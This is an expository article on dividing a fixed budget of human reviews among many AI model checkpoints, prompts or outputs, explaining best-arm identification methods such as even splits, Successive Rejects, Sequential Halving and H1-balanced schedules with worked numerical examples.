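# How to divide a fixed budget of human reviews among many AI outputs or model checkpoints

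## The problem: many candidates, few reviews

Teams that build or deploy language models often have to pick one version out of many using human judgement. The versions may be checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training), prompts (the written instructions that steer a model), or single outputs, such as drafts of the same answer. People read samples and score them, but careful reading is slow and expensive, so the team can afford only a limited number of scores. It must decide how many versions to review, how many scores to collect for each, and which version to keep. Statisticians have studied similar problems since the 1950s, as Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) recount in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*. The modern name, best-arm identification, comes from the example of a gambler trying to find which of several slot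 machines ("one-armed bandits") has the best average payout.

For example, a team might have 16 checkpoints and money for 960 human reviews. In each review, one person reads one new output from one checkpoint and marks it pass or fail. Over an unlimited number of reviews, the best checkpoint would pass 80% of the time, the runner-up 70%, and each of the other 14 would pass 50%. The team does not know these rates and sees only the marks, which can be very misleading when there are few of them. After ten reviews of each checkpoint, there is a better than even chance that at least one of the 50% checkpoints has eight or more passes, and the best checkpoint averages eight.

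In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) have the organisers of a human evaluation decide at each step which model a person should evaluate next, with machine translation as the test case. At TREC 2024, an evaluation campaign for search systems with human judging provided by the US standards agency NIST, systems could cite up to 20 passages in support of each sentence they wrote. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) explains that the organisers did not have the budget for people to check every citation. They chose to cover many topics thinly rather than a few thoroughly, and the judges read only the first passage cited for each sentence. Whether the reviews are divided among models or topics, breadth (how many things people look at) times depth (how many reviews each one gets) cannot exceed the budget.

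### Two kinds of candidate

A team can keep running a checkpoint or a prompt on new questions and sending the answers to reviewers until the budget runs out. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines a prompt's true score as an average over both the task's inputs and the different answers the model may give to each input.

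A single output is a fixed text, so the only randomness in its scores comes from the readers. Its "true score" is the average over everyone who might read it. A second score from the same person is hardly a new measurement, because the person remembers the first reading. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a language model can answer the same question independently many times, whereas people cannot completely forget what they thought before. Sending the text to new readers avoids this problem until there are no new readers left.

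Reviews of a checkpoint are not automatically independent either. To provide independent evidence about the checkpoint as a whole, each review must cover a new question as well as a new answer. Wang splits the variation in a model's scores into differences between questions and differences between the model's answers to the same question. Asking one question many times reduces only the second part. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where the pass rates of individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, collecting more answers to each question in a fixed set reduces the variance of the average score by at most two thirds.

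### The formal model

The standard version of the problem comes from *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010). The team has *K* candidates and a budget of *T* reviews. Each candidate has its own probability distribution of scores between 0 and 1, with an unknown mean. At each step the team picks a candidate and receives one score, drawn at random from that candidate's distribution. After *T* reviews it names one candidate as its choice. In the example, *K* is 16 and *T* is 960. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, so a candidate's mean is its true pass rate.

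A candidate's gap is how far its true mean falls below the best candidate's. Here the runner-up has a gap of 0.10 and the other fourteen have gaps of 0.30. The error probability is the chance that the team picks a candidate other than the best. It treats all mistakes alike, so Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, prefer to measure simple regret, which is the gap of the candidate the team chose.

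The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose method A picks the wrong checkpoint 10% of the time, and always picks the runner-up when it errs. Method B errs only 5% of the time, but then always picks one of the 50% checkpoints. B has the lower error probability, but it loses an average of 1.5 percentage points of pass rate, compared with 1 for A. A team that will ship the winner probably cares more about regret. Much of the mathematics uses error probability because it is easier to handle, and Audibert and colleagues show that expected regret is at least the error probability times the smallest gap and at most the error probability.

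Neither measure penalises the team for reviewing bad candidates along the way. This separates the problem from the older and better-known bandit problem, in which every draw counts towards the total. Bubeck and colleagues compare a medical trial with cosmetics testing. In a trial for a severe disease, each patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so the trial has to favour whichever treatment seems to be working. A firm testing formulas for a cream cares about the one it will eventually sell, and a team reviewing checkpoints is in the same position. Bubeck and colleagues also prove that the better a method's guarantee on its total during testing, the weaker its guarantee on the final choice must be. Shi and colleagues accordingly criticise earlier work on prompt selection for borrowing methods built to maximise the running total.

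### How hard a given problem is

The usual measure of difficulty adds up, over every candidate except the best, one divided by the square of the gap:

H1 = Σ 1/gap²

The runner-up contributes 1/0.1², or 100, and each of the other fourteen contributes 1/0.3², or about 11.1, for a total of about 256. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) defines the sum this way. The formal definition in Audibert and colleagues also includes the best candidate, using the smallest gap, which would raise the total to about 356. The two versions never differ by more than a factor of two.

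The square arises because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, so halving the error takes four times as many reviews. Suppose the team wants the standard deviation of the difference between two observed pass rates to be half the true gap. It then needs about 148 reviews of each checkpoint to compare the 80% checkpoint with the 70% one, and about 18 of each to compare 80% with 50%.

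One close rival therefore adds as much to H1 as nine of the distant ones. In the example, the fourteen weak checkpoints together still add more than the runner-up, 156 to 100, but only because there are so many of them. If the runner-up were at 78% instead of 70%, it would add 2,500 by itself, raising H1 to about 2,660 and making the other fourteen almost irrelevant.

Audibert and colleagues show that H1 gives the order of magnitude of the number of reviews needed to find the best candidate with reasonable probability, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of *K*. By this measure, 960 reviews is a workable budget for the original example but far too small when the runner-up is at 78%. In that case, though, choosing the runner-up would lower the pass rate by only two points, which many teams would not mind.

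H1 gives only the rough scale of the budget. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) proves that with three or more candidates, no single measure of difficulty fully characterises the problem. The proof compares real methods with an imaginary team that knows all the true means and divides its reviews in the best fixed proportions. For any method without that knowledge, there is some set of *K* candidates for which the error probability falls, as the budget grows, at no more than 1/(1 + (ln *K*)/8) of the informed team's rate. With 16 candidates, that fraction is about 74%.

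### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

A team can also set up the same search with fixed confidence. It decides what risk of error it will accept, say 5%, and keeps reviewing until the evidence meets that standard, however long that takes. With a fixed budget, the team decides the number of reviews and tries to minimize the probability of error. Carpentier and Locatelli describe fixed confidence as a problem of when to stop, and fixed budget as a problem of allocating resources.

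The number of reviews needed to guarantee 95% certainty depends on the gaps between candidates, which nobody knows beforehand. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) proves a lower bound on the average number of reviews that any method with this guarantee must use. In the running example, the bound is about 575 reviews, but it rises to about 9,000 if the runner-up is at 78%. Few teams can keep commissioning reviews until they reach a chosen level of certainty. They have a contract for a set number of judgements, a few experts for a fortnight, or a release date, so they usually face the fixed-budget problem.

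A fixed-budget method has to name a candidate but does not have to certify that the choice is correct, as Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*. They show how to convert a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one. The converted method divides the budget into stages, runs the original method first with a very strict standard of certainty and then with looser ones, and keeps the answer from the first stage that finishes within its share. It needs no more reviews than the original, up to logarithmic factors. Carpentier and Locatelli proved that, on some problems, a logarithmic factor is unavoidable for a fixed-budget team that does not know H1 in advance. This factor is of the order of ln *K*, which is about 2.8 for 16 candidates.

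### What the theory assumes

All of this mathematics rests on a simple and rather strict picture of reviewing:

- Each score is an independent draw from the distribution of the candidate under review.
- That distribution stays the same from the first review to the last.
- Every review uses up the same amount of budget and gives information about one candidate only.
- One candidate is strictly better than all the others.

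In this view, the order of the reviews doesn't affect the scores, and a checkpoint's sixtieth score is as reliable as its first.

Zouhar and colleagues begin by assuming that items arrive in random order and cost the same to judge, and that annotators do not drift. They then allow for items of unequal difficulty by treating each score as the sum of the model's quality, the item's difficulty and random noise, which lets them compare models that people judged on different items. Their formula has no term for the reviewer or for how long the reviewer has been working. In *Which LLM to pick?*, Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) study a case where a person writes a reference answer and software compares every model's answer with it. Each annotation then informs the team about all the candidates, so the team has to choose which questions to annotate, not how to divide reviews between candidates.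 This works where a reference answer makes sense, but a reviewer who marks one output pass or fail gives the team information about only that candidate.

When people do the scoring, the assumption most likely to fail is that the distribution of scores stays the same, because a reviewer who has read several hundred outputs may well score the next one differently than they would have at the start.

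In the model of Audibert and colleagues, the team can use any rule to choose which candidate to review at each step, and giving every candidate the same number of reviews is only one option. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barrier, Garivier and Stoltz, 2022) presents equal division as an easy example of a strategy whose error probability shrinks exponentially with the budget. Equal division is hard to beat with two candidates, but with more than two, Kaufmann and colleagues call it "not desirable", and Zouhar and colleagues object that it uses reviews on models that are already clearly behind.

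There are four main views on how to use the budget. The simplest is an even split, in which each of the 16 checkpoints gets 60 reviews and the team keeps the one with the highest pass rate. Elimination in rounds also starts with equal reviews, but the team drops the weakest candidates after each round and divides the remaining reviews equally among the survivors. In adaptive allocation, the team uses all the scores so far to decide which candidate gets each new review. The fourth view is that reviewers should read widely enough to learn what they are looking for before they rank anything.

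## First view: give every candidate the same number of reviews

With an even split, the team sets the number of reviews per candidate before reviewing starts and doesn't change it, whatever the scores are. In the running example, that number is 60.

### Why teams choose it

The plan does not depend on the scores, so the team can write the whole schedule on the first day, tell reviewers how much work to expect, and send out all 960 outputs at once, whereas a method that reacts to scores has to wait for them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call fixed designs "simple and robust" in *AExGym*, a collection of test problems for adaptive experiments. They note that large technology companies still rely mostly on fixed A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and they consider practitioners' reluctance to use adaptive methods "well-founded".

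An even split also measures every candidate about equally well. After 60 pass/fail marks, the standard error of a checkpoint's pass rate is at most 6.5 percentage points, whether the checkpoint ranks first or last. This helps if the winner is too slow or expensive and the team needs a second choice. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024), which draws on marketing experiments at Amazon, adds that a plain average is unbiased if performance is stable and the team fixes each option's share of the traffic beforehand. The average becomes biased when the shares depend on earlier results. For example, a candidate with bad luck at the start may get few further reviews, so its average stays too low.

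Finally, when every candidate gets the same number of reviews, early scores cannot affect how later reviews are divided. Fiez and colleagues describe a test of two marketing messages, A and B, in which an algorithm sent more traffic to whichever message seemed more likely to be better. B did better than A on most days, but after the eighth day the algorithm sent most of the traffic to A. On the fourteenth day, the experimenter still could not show that A was better, because B had received too little traffic for a proper comparison.

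The same thing can happen with reviews. Suppose reviewers pass 50% of prompt A's outputs and 55% of prompt B's on Monday. On Tuesday they are more lenient and pass 75% and 80%. If the team reviews 50 outputs from each prompt on Monday, then 90 from A and only 10 from B on Tuesday, A's overall pass rate is 66% and B's is 59%, although B was better on both days. If the team reviews equal numbers from each prompt each day, B keeps its five-point lead. An even split protects against this problem only if reviewers see the candidates mixed together, not one after another.

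### The running example

With 60 reviews each, how often does the 70% checkpoint outscore the 80% one? A single pass/fail mark has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true pass rate. This is 0.16 for the best checkpoint and 0.21 for the runner-up. Averaging 60 independent marks divides the variance by 60, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances:

variance of the difference = (0.16 + 0.21)/60 ≈ 0.0062

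standard deviation = √0.0062 ≈ 0.079

true gap in standard deviations = 0.10/0.079 ≈ 1.27

The team has about a 10% chance of ranking these two checkpoints in the wrong order, because a value drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution falls more than 1.27 standard deviations below the mean about 10% of the time. This chance of error assumes that the team settles ties, which happen about 4% of the time, with a coin toss.

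Each of the other fourteen checkpoints is 3.6 standard deviations behind the best, so its chance of coming out ahead is about 1 in 7,000. The chance that any of the fourteen does is roughly 1 in 500. Yet they receive 840 of the 960 reviews, leaving 120 for the two real contenders.

If the team knew which two checkpoints were the top two, it could give them 480 reviews each, and its chance of error would fall to about 1 in 6,000. Giving 270 reviews to each of the top two and 30 to each of the others would lower it to about 1.4%. The team can't plan either division in advance because it doesn't know which two checkpoints to favour, but the figures show how much it could gain by identifying them as the reviews come in. With an even split, the team would need about 200 reviews per checkpoint, or 3,200 in all, to get the error down to 1%.

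The usual measure of a problem's difficulty for the even split is *K* divided by the square of the smallest gap, which treats every candidate as if it were as close to the best as the runner-up is. In the example, this measure is 16/0.1² = 1,600, while H1, which uses each candidate's own gap, is about 256.

### Two candidates

With only two candidates, there are no stragglers to waste reviews on. Kaufmann and colleagues solve the case where the scores follow normal distributions with known standard deviations, σ1 and σ2. If the candidates get *n*1 and *n*2 reviews, the variance of the difference between their averages is

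σ1²/*n*1 + σ2²/*n*2

For a fixed total number of reviews, the variance of the difference between two candidates' average scores is smallest when each candidate's number of reviews is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It gives more reviews to the noisier candidate, regardless of which is ahead. If both are equally noisy, it splits the reviews evenly. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that, in this case, no method that reliably finds the better candidate as the budget grows can make its error probability shrink at a faster exponential rate than the even split does.

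If some candidates' scores are noisier than others, an even split wastes some of the budget. Suppose reviewers score two prompts out of 100, and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points for one prompt and 30 for the other. With 100 reviews, Neyman allocation gives the first prompt 25 reviews and the second 75, and the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of 4 points. An even split would need 125 reviews to be as precise. In the worst case, where one candidate has almost no noise, an even split needs nearly twice as many reviews as Neyman allocation.

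A team rarely knows the standard deviations beforehand, but it can estimate them as the scores come in. *Minimax Optimal Simple Regret in Two-Armed Best-Arm Identification* (Kato, 2024) proves that a method of this kind achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret as the budget grows. *Optimal Best Arm Identification in Two-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget* (Kato, Ariu and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for the error probability when the gap is very small. *Generalized Neyman Allocation for Locally Minimax Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2024) extends the approach to more than two candidates, again for very small gaps.

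For pass/fail marks, an uneven split gains almost nothing. The standard deviations of the 80% and 70% checkpoints are 0.40 and 0.46, so Neyman allocation would divide 120 reviews into 56 and 64, which lowers the variance by about half a percent compared with an even split. Kato shows that for such marks, the rule that performs best in the worst case is the even split.

In *Open Problem* (2023), Qin asked whether any rule could beat the even split on some pairs of pass rates without doing worse on others, and tended to believe that some adaptive methods would have an advantage. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) proved in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* that, for two pass/fail candidates, any rule that beats the even split on one pair of pass rates must do worse on another, at least when the budget is large.

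The proof examines the scores a team is likely to have when it makes a mistake. If the team wrongly prefers the 70% checkpoint to the 80% one, the most likely reason is that both have passed about 75% of the time, so their scores are nearly tied. If an adaptive rule divides reviews evenly in near ties, it has no advantage over the even split in the cases that produce errors. If it gives one checkpoint more reviews in near ties, it does worse than the even split for some other pair of pass rates.

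The proof covers only two candidates with pass/fail scores, and Wang, Ariu and Proutiere leave the question open for three or more. *Box Thirding* (2026) cites the result as if it covered any number of candidates.

### Scores set by an adversary

Another argument that the even split is optimal holds for any number of candidates and does not need stable scores. In *Best of both worlds*, a revised version of a 2018 paper, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) imagine an adversary who, before the reviewing starts, chooses any score between 0 and 1 for every candidate at every step. At each step the team picks a candidate and sees only that candidate's score for that step. The best candidate is the one with the highest total over all steps, including the scores the team never saw.

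Nobody supposes that reviewers are conspiring against the team. The adversary is a way of asking for a guarantee that holds however the scores change over time. If the team picks a candidate at random at each step, with equal chances, its error probability is at most

*K* · exp(−3*T*/(28*H*)), where *H* = *K*/(smallest gap)²

Here the gaps are differences between average scores over the whole table. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. In the first half of the reviewing, at least one of the weaker candidates must get no more than about *T*/*K* reviews on average. The adversary can make that candidate slightly better or slightly worse than its main rival overall, and put all the evidence of the difference in the first half, when the candidate gets few reviews. This optimality is loose, because the constants in the two bounds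 differ by a factor of about 300. It also concerns only the worst table, and other methods may do better on less adversarial tables.

The guarantee applies when checkpoints are picked at random. If the order is fixed and the adversary knows that checkpoint 1 comes up at steps 1, 17, 33 and so on, it can put misleading scores at those steps. So a team that wants this protection should keep the order unpredictable. Independent random picks would give each checkpoint 60 reviews on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5. A team could instead give each checkpoint exactly 60 reviews and shuffle the order, which keeps most of the simplicity, although the theorem does not strictly cover it.

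Rules that drop candidates early can fail badly when a candidate scores poorly at first and well later. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can be as good as elimination when scores are stable and also as good as random picks when they are not. For example, a candidate might be slightly the best throughout, or it might do badly at first for just long enough to lose on total score. A method that gives the candidate few reviews during that early stretch can barely tell the two cases apart, so the more reliably the method picks the candidate in the first case, the more often it wrongly picks it in the second.

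Their compromise, called P1 (short for ProbabilityONE), works as follows:

1. Rank all the candidates by their estimated totals so far.
2. Pick the next candidate at random, with the first-ranked twice as likely as the second, three times as likely as the third, and so on.
3. Divide the resulting score by the probability of that pick, so that rarely reviewed candidates are not underestimated, and add it to the candidate's total.
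4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then choose the candidate with the highest total.

With 16 checkpoints, the current leader has a 30% chance of getting the next review, and the last-placed checkpoint has just under a 2% chance. With equal chances, each would have 6.25%. P1 never drops a candidate, so one that starts badly can recover.

The table gives three measures of difficulty. A lower number means fewer reviews are needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The last two rows are simulated problems from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

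| Problem | Elimination, stable scores | P1, stable scores | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (16 candidates) | 200 | 533 | 1,600 |
| 20 candidates: 50%, 48%, and eighteen at 37% | 5,000 | 7,692 | 50,000 |
| 20 candidates: 50%, and nineteen at 40% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When one rival is close and the rest are far behind, P1 keeps much of the advantage of elimination. But the logarithmic factors are so large that, with 16 candidates, P1's proven guarantee allows a difficulty up to 23 times the figure in the table, which would make it worse than the even split. Simulations with stable scores provide better evidence, and in them the error rates of the three methods closely followed these measures. Xiong, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits*, call P1 the "gold standard" for A/B tests in unpredictable conditions, but recommend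 it for fewer than about ten options.

Real scores are probably less misleading than the adversary's. In the Amazon experiments, Fiez and colleagues found that the performance of all the options rose and fell considerably from day to day, but the differences between them were steadier.

### Do adaptive methods always win?

The usual objection to the even split is that a method that learns from the scores must beat one that ignores them. With a large enough budget, this is true if there are at least three candidates, most of them are well behind the leaders, the scores are independent draws from unchanging distributions, and the team sees the scores in time to redirect the remaining reviews. The running example meets these conditions by design. By the measures in the table, elimination needs about an eighth as many reviews as the even split in that example, before logarithmic factors.

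If all the losing candidates are equally far behind, the advantage disappears. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) concludes that the even split is then moderately better than the two standard elimination methods, Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere give an exact comparison for three candidates with pass rates of 50%, 30% and 30%. For large budgets, Successive Rejects needs about 1% more reviews than the even split to reach the same error probability. Because this difference is so small, and Successive Rejects can save most of the budget in other cases, equal gaps are a weak reason to avoid adapting.

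Changing scores and slow feedback are better reasons for equal allocation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested several adaptive methods on 241 problems built from A/B tests at the online retailer ASOS, where results drifted naturally over time. The methods could change their allocation only between large batches of users, and all of them were worse than equal allocation at finding the best option. In a related test with smaller batches, one adaptive method also did worse than equal allocation when it updated once per batch, but did much better when it updated after every user. A review team can check its scores every evening, or even after each review, so slow feedback should be less of a problem for it than for a website. Drift is harder to avoid when the same few people do all the scoring.

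## Second view: drop the weakest candidates in rounds

Elimination methods save some of the reviews that an even split would give to candidates with almost no chance of winning. Only the remaining candidates need equal numbers of reviews, which keeps their averages easy to compare.

In both standard versions, the team decides before starting when each cut will happen and how many reviews will come before it. The scores determine only which candidates are dropped. Reviewers can therefore know their workload in advance, but nobody knows which checkpoints they will be reading in the last week.

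### Successive Rejects

Audibert and colleagues introduced Successive Rejects alongside their formal model of the problem. It drops one candidate at a time:

1. Review all the remaining candidates until each has the number of reviews set for this phase.
2. Drop the candidate with the lowest average over all its scores so far, settling ties by lot.
3. Repeat until one candidate is left, and choose it.

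When *s* candidates remain, each should have this many reviews in total before the next cut:

(*T* − *K*)/(*L* · *s*), rounded up, where *L* = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*)

For 16 candidates, *L* is about 2.88. The team in the example makes its first cut when each remaining checkpoint has a total of 21 reviews, its second at 22 and its third at 24. When eight checkpoints are left, each has a total of 41 reviews before the next cut, and the two finalists end with 164 each. The schedule uses 950 of the 960 reviews, and the other ten are left over because of rounding.

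The logarithm of *K* comes from *L*. If the team knew that only *s* of the candidates were worth comparing, it could divide the whole budget among them and give each one *T*/*s* reviews, which is 60 each for all sixteen or 480 each for two. The team doesn't know which value of *s* matters, so it prepares for every value from 16 down to 2. Doing so in full would take *L* times the budget, or about 2,765 reviews, so the team scales every stage down by a factor of *L*, and the finalists get 164 reviews each instead of 480. *L* rises slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.9 for 16 to 5.6 for 256.

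Audibert and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1,

error probability ≤ *K*(*K* − 1)/2 · exp(−(*T* − *K*)/(*L* · H2))

H2 is closely related to H1. It is the largest value of a losing candidate's rank divided by the square of its gap, with candidates ranked from best to worst. In the example, the runner-up gives 2/0.1², or 200, and the last-placed checkpoint gives 16/0.3², or about 178, so H2 is 200.

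The proof uses the fact that the worst candidate is still present before the first cut, at least one of the two worst is present before the second, and so on. The team can therefore lose the best candidate only if it scores no higher than a candidate whose true quality is much lower. The gaps in quality get smaller as the field shrinks, but by then each survivor has more reviews.

The bound is much too loose to forecast the error in a real project. In the example it comes to about 23, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 5% would take about 4,500 reviews. The real risk is far lower. After 164 marks each, the 70% checkpoint is ahead of the 80% one about 1.8% of the time, compared with about 10% under the even split, and the best checkpoint hardly ever drops out before then.

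*An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* recounts that researchers long assumed a cleverer method could avoid the logarithmic factor. Carpentier and Locatelli showed otherwise. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere, 2023) restates their result as follows: for every method, there is some problem of difficulty *H* on which the error probability exceeds exp(−400*T*/(*H* ln *K*)). Successive Rejects is therefore optimal in the worst case up to a constant, though a constant of 400 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

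Audibert and colleagues also simulated seven problems with between 4 and 30 candidates, using pass/fail scores and a budget close to H1. Successive Rejects did substantially better than the even split on all seven. But they thought their method might be "too static", because a candidate that is clearly going to be dropped next keeps receiving reviews until the phase ends. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere address this with Continuous Rejects, which can drop a candidate after any review if it is far enough behind. They prove that it has a better guarantee than Successive Rejects.

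### Sequential Halving

A team that used Successive Rejects on 16 checkpoints would have to stop and make a cut fifteen times. Some of the early phases are tiny: between the first and second cuts, the reviewers mark one more output from each of fifteen checkpoints. Sequential Halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced, needs only four rounds:

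1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds. The number of rounds is log2 *K*, rounded up, so 16 candidates need four rounds of 240 reviews.
2. In each round, divide that round's reviews equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Keep the better half and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

In the example, sixteen checkpoints get 15 reviews each in the first round. Eight get 30 each in the second, four get 60 each in the third, and the last two get 120 each, which brings their totals to 225 reviews each.

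Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh (2016), in *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, set the error bounds of the two methods side by side. For Sequential Halving the bound is

error probability ≤ 3 log2 *K* · exp(−*T*/(8 · H2 · log2 *K*))

For 16 candidates, the number in front of the exponential is 12 in the bound for Sequential Halving and 120 in the bound for Successive Rejects. Because of this smaller number, the budget that guarantees a fixed target error grows more slowly with the number of candidates, *K*. It grows with the logarithm of *K* times the logarithm of that logarithm, rather than with the square of the logarithm, which is why Karnin and colleagues describe their gap from the lower bound as "only doubly-logarithmic". But the factor of 8 inside the exponential outweighs this advantage unless the number of candidates is astronomically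 large. In the example, the bound for Sequential Halving guarantees a 5% error only with about 35,000 reviews.

The better reason to choose halving is that it has few stopping points. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, counted how often each method has to look up a candidate's current standing. With 16 candidates, halving does this 33 times and Successive Rejects 136 times. They were choosing between settings for training a model, where each lookup requires a compute-heavy test on a partly trained model. By dropping weak settings early, they typically matched the accuracy of the baseline methods about ten times as fast. For a review team, looking up an average takes no effort, but every cut interrupts the work because the team must collect outstanding scores, decide which candidates stay, and produce new outputs from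 those that remain.

Reviews also tend to arrive in batches, for example when five people each mark 20 outputs in a day. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that collecting scores in batches of a fixed size does not make halving worse under practical conditions. A team that does not know its final budget can start with a small one and double it until no more reviews are available, reusing the scores it already has. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that this takes at most twice the budget that would have been enough.

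Giving every candidate in a round the same number of reviews makes sense when their scores are about equally noisy. Otherwise, candidates with noisier scores should get more reviews, for the same reason that Neyman allocation gives them more when there are two candidates. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) adapts halving in this way, with one version for known variances and another that estimates them during the reviewing. Both versions beat earlier methods in most of the paper's tests.

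### Keeping or discarding the earlier scores

The original version of Sequential Halving ranks the survivors on the current round's scores alone, while Successive Rejects uses every score a candidate has received. In the example, the original version compares the two finalists on the 120 new reviews each receives and leaves out the 105 each already had.

The calculation is the same as for the even split:

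120 reviews each: standard deviation = √(0.37/120) ≈ 0.056, so the gap is 1.80 standard deviations

225 reviews each: standard deviation = √(0.37/225) ≈ 0.041, so the gap is 2.47 standard deviations

If both top checkpoints reach the final, the 70% checkpoint wins about 3.6% of the time when only the fresh reviews count. If all 225 reviews counted, it would win about 0.7% of the time. Discarding the old scores makes a mistake in the final about five times as likely.

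One argument for discarding scores from earlier rounds is that luck slightly inflates the survivors' scores, since a candidate has to score well to survive. Fresh scores avoid this bias, and they make the mathematics easier because each round is independent of the ones before. But the inflation cannot push the risk of error in the final above about 0.7%. Suppose someone had drawn all 225 marks for both checkpoints before the reviewing began. The runner-up would be ahead on the full set in about 0.7% of cases, and the final can go wrong only in those cases, whatever happened in the earlier rounds.

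Later versions of halving therefore keep the reviews from earlier rounds. Jamieson and Talwalkar rank candidates on cumulative results, and so does the version in *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026). All the survivors have the same number of reviews at each cut, so a plain average is enough to rank them. A team should also use its earlier reviews, provided that marks are comparable from the first week to the last.

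Keeping the old scores doesn't prevent mistakes in the first round, when the team drops half the checkpoints after only 15 marks each. The best checkpoint has just under a 1% chance of being dropped then. Over all four rounds, its chance of being dropped is about 4% if the team ranks on each round's new scores alone and about 1.5% if it keeps all the scores, so in the second case most of the risk comes from the first round.

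The first cut drops the runner-up more often than the best candidate, about 7% of the time, which matters to a team that may need a second choice. The average scores of dropped candidates are also biased, as can happen whenever earlier scores decide which candidates get more reviews. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that, under Sequential Halving, the average score of a candidate that does not win is too low on average. Even without this bias, the measured pass rate of a checkpoint that passes half the time has a standard error of 13 percentage points after 15 pass/fail marks.

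No timetable helps much when the two best candidates are nearly equal. If the runner-up's true pass rate is 78%, two points below the best, it wins a final of 225 reviews each about 30% of the time, so the average loss is about 0.6 points. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound for this situation. It limits the chance that halving returns a candidate more than a chosen distance below the best, and it does not depend on the gap between the top two.

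### A better timetable for the cuts

Under Successive Rejects, the number of reviews per survivor is proportional to 1/*s*. Shahrampour and colleagues replace *s* with a power of *s*, which lets the team shift reviews towards or away from the final stages. The best power depends on the number of close rivals, which the team does not know.

*Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, October 2026) gives the best review schedule for the worst case. Its method, H1-balanced Successive Rejects, differs from the original only in the number of reviews before each cut.

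Suppose *s* candidates are left, including the best, and each has *m* reviews. The team drops the best only if it comes last, below all *s* − 1 rivals at once. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², Khair and Komiyama show that the chance of this is at most

exp(−*m*(*s* − 1)²/(2*s*σ² · H1))

For a given H1, this mistake is least likely when many candidates are left. If many rivals share the same total difficulty, each must be further behind the best than a single rival would be. For the mistake to happen, the best candidate must also fall below all of them at the same cut.

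The number of reviews each candidate needs for a given level of safety is therefore proportional to 2*s*/(*s* − 1)². This is 0.14 when sixteen candidates are left and 4 when two are left, so each finalist needs about 28 times as many reviews as each candidate at the first cut. Under the original timetable, each finalist gets only about eight times as many.

When the budget is large, the least safe cut determines how fast the total error falls. Extra reviews before any other cut are mostly wasted, so the best plan makes all the cuts equally safe. Khair and Komiyama set the number of reviews per survivor to

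1 + (*T* − *K*)/*D* · 2*s*/(*s* − 1)², with the second part rounded down

where *D* is the number that makes the total fit the budget. It is about 13.8 for 16 candidates. The team then makes its first cut after only 10 reviews each, and the finalists end with 274.

The table compares the timetables on the running example. The last two rows assume that the two best checkpoints reach the final.

| | Even split | Sequential Halving | Successive Rejects | H1-balanced |
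|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews each before a cut from 16 | – | 15 | 21 | 10 |
| Reviews each before a cut from 8 | – | 45 | 41 | 23 |
| Reviews each before a cut from 4 | – | 105 | 82 | 61 |
| Final reviews for each of the top two | 60 | 225 | 164 | 274 |
| Reviews spent on the other fourteen | 840 | 510 | 622 | 403 |
| Chance of ranking the top two wrongly | 10% | 3.6% (fresh scores) or 0.7% (all scores) | 1.8% | 0.3% |

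The H1-balanced timetable does best in the final, but it is more likely to eliminate the best checkpoint if that checkpoint's early marks are poor. After ten marks each, the best checkpoint has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of coming last out of sixteen, but thirteen more cuts follow before the final, most of them when each remaining checkpoint has fewer than 30 marks.

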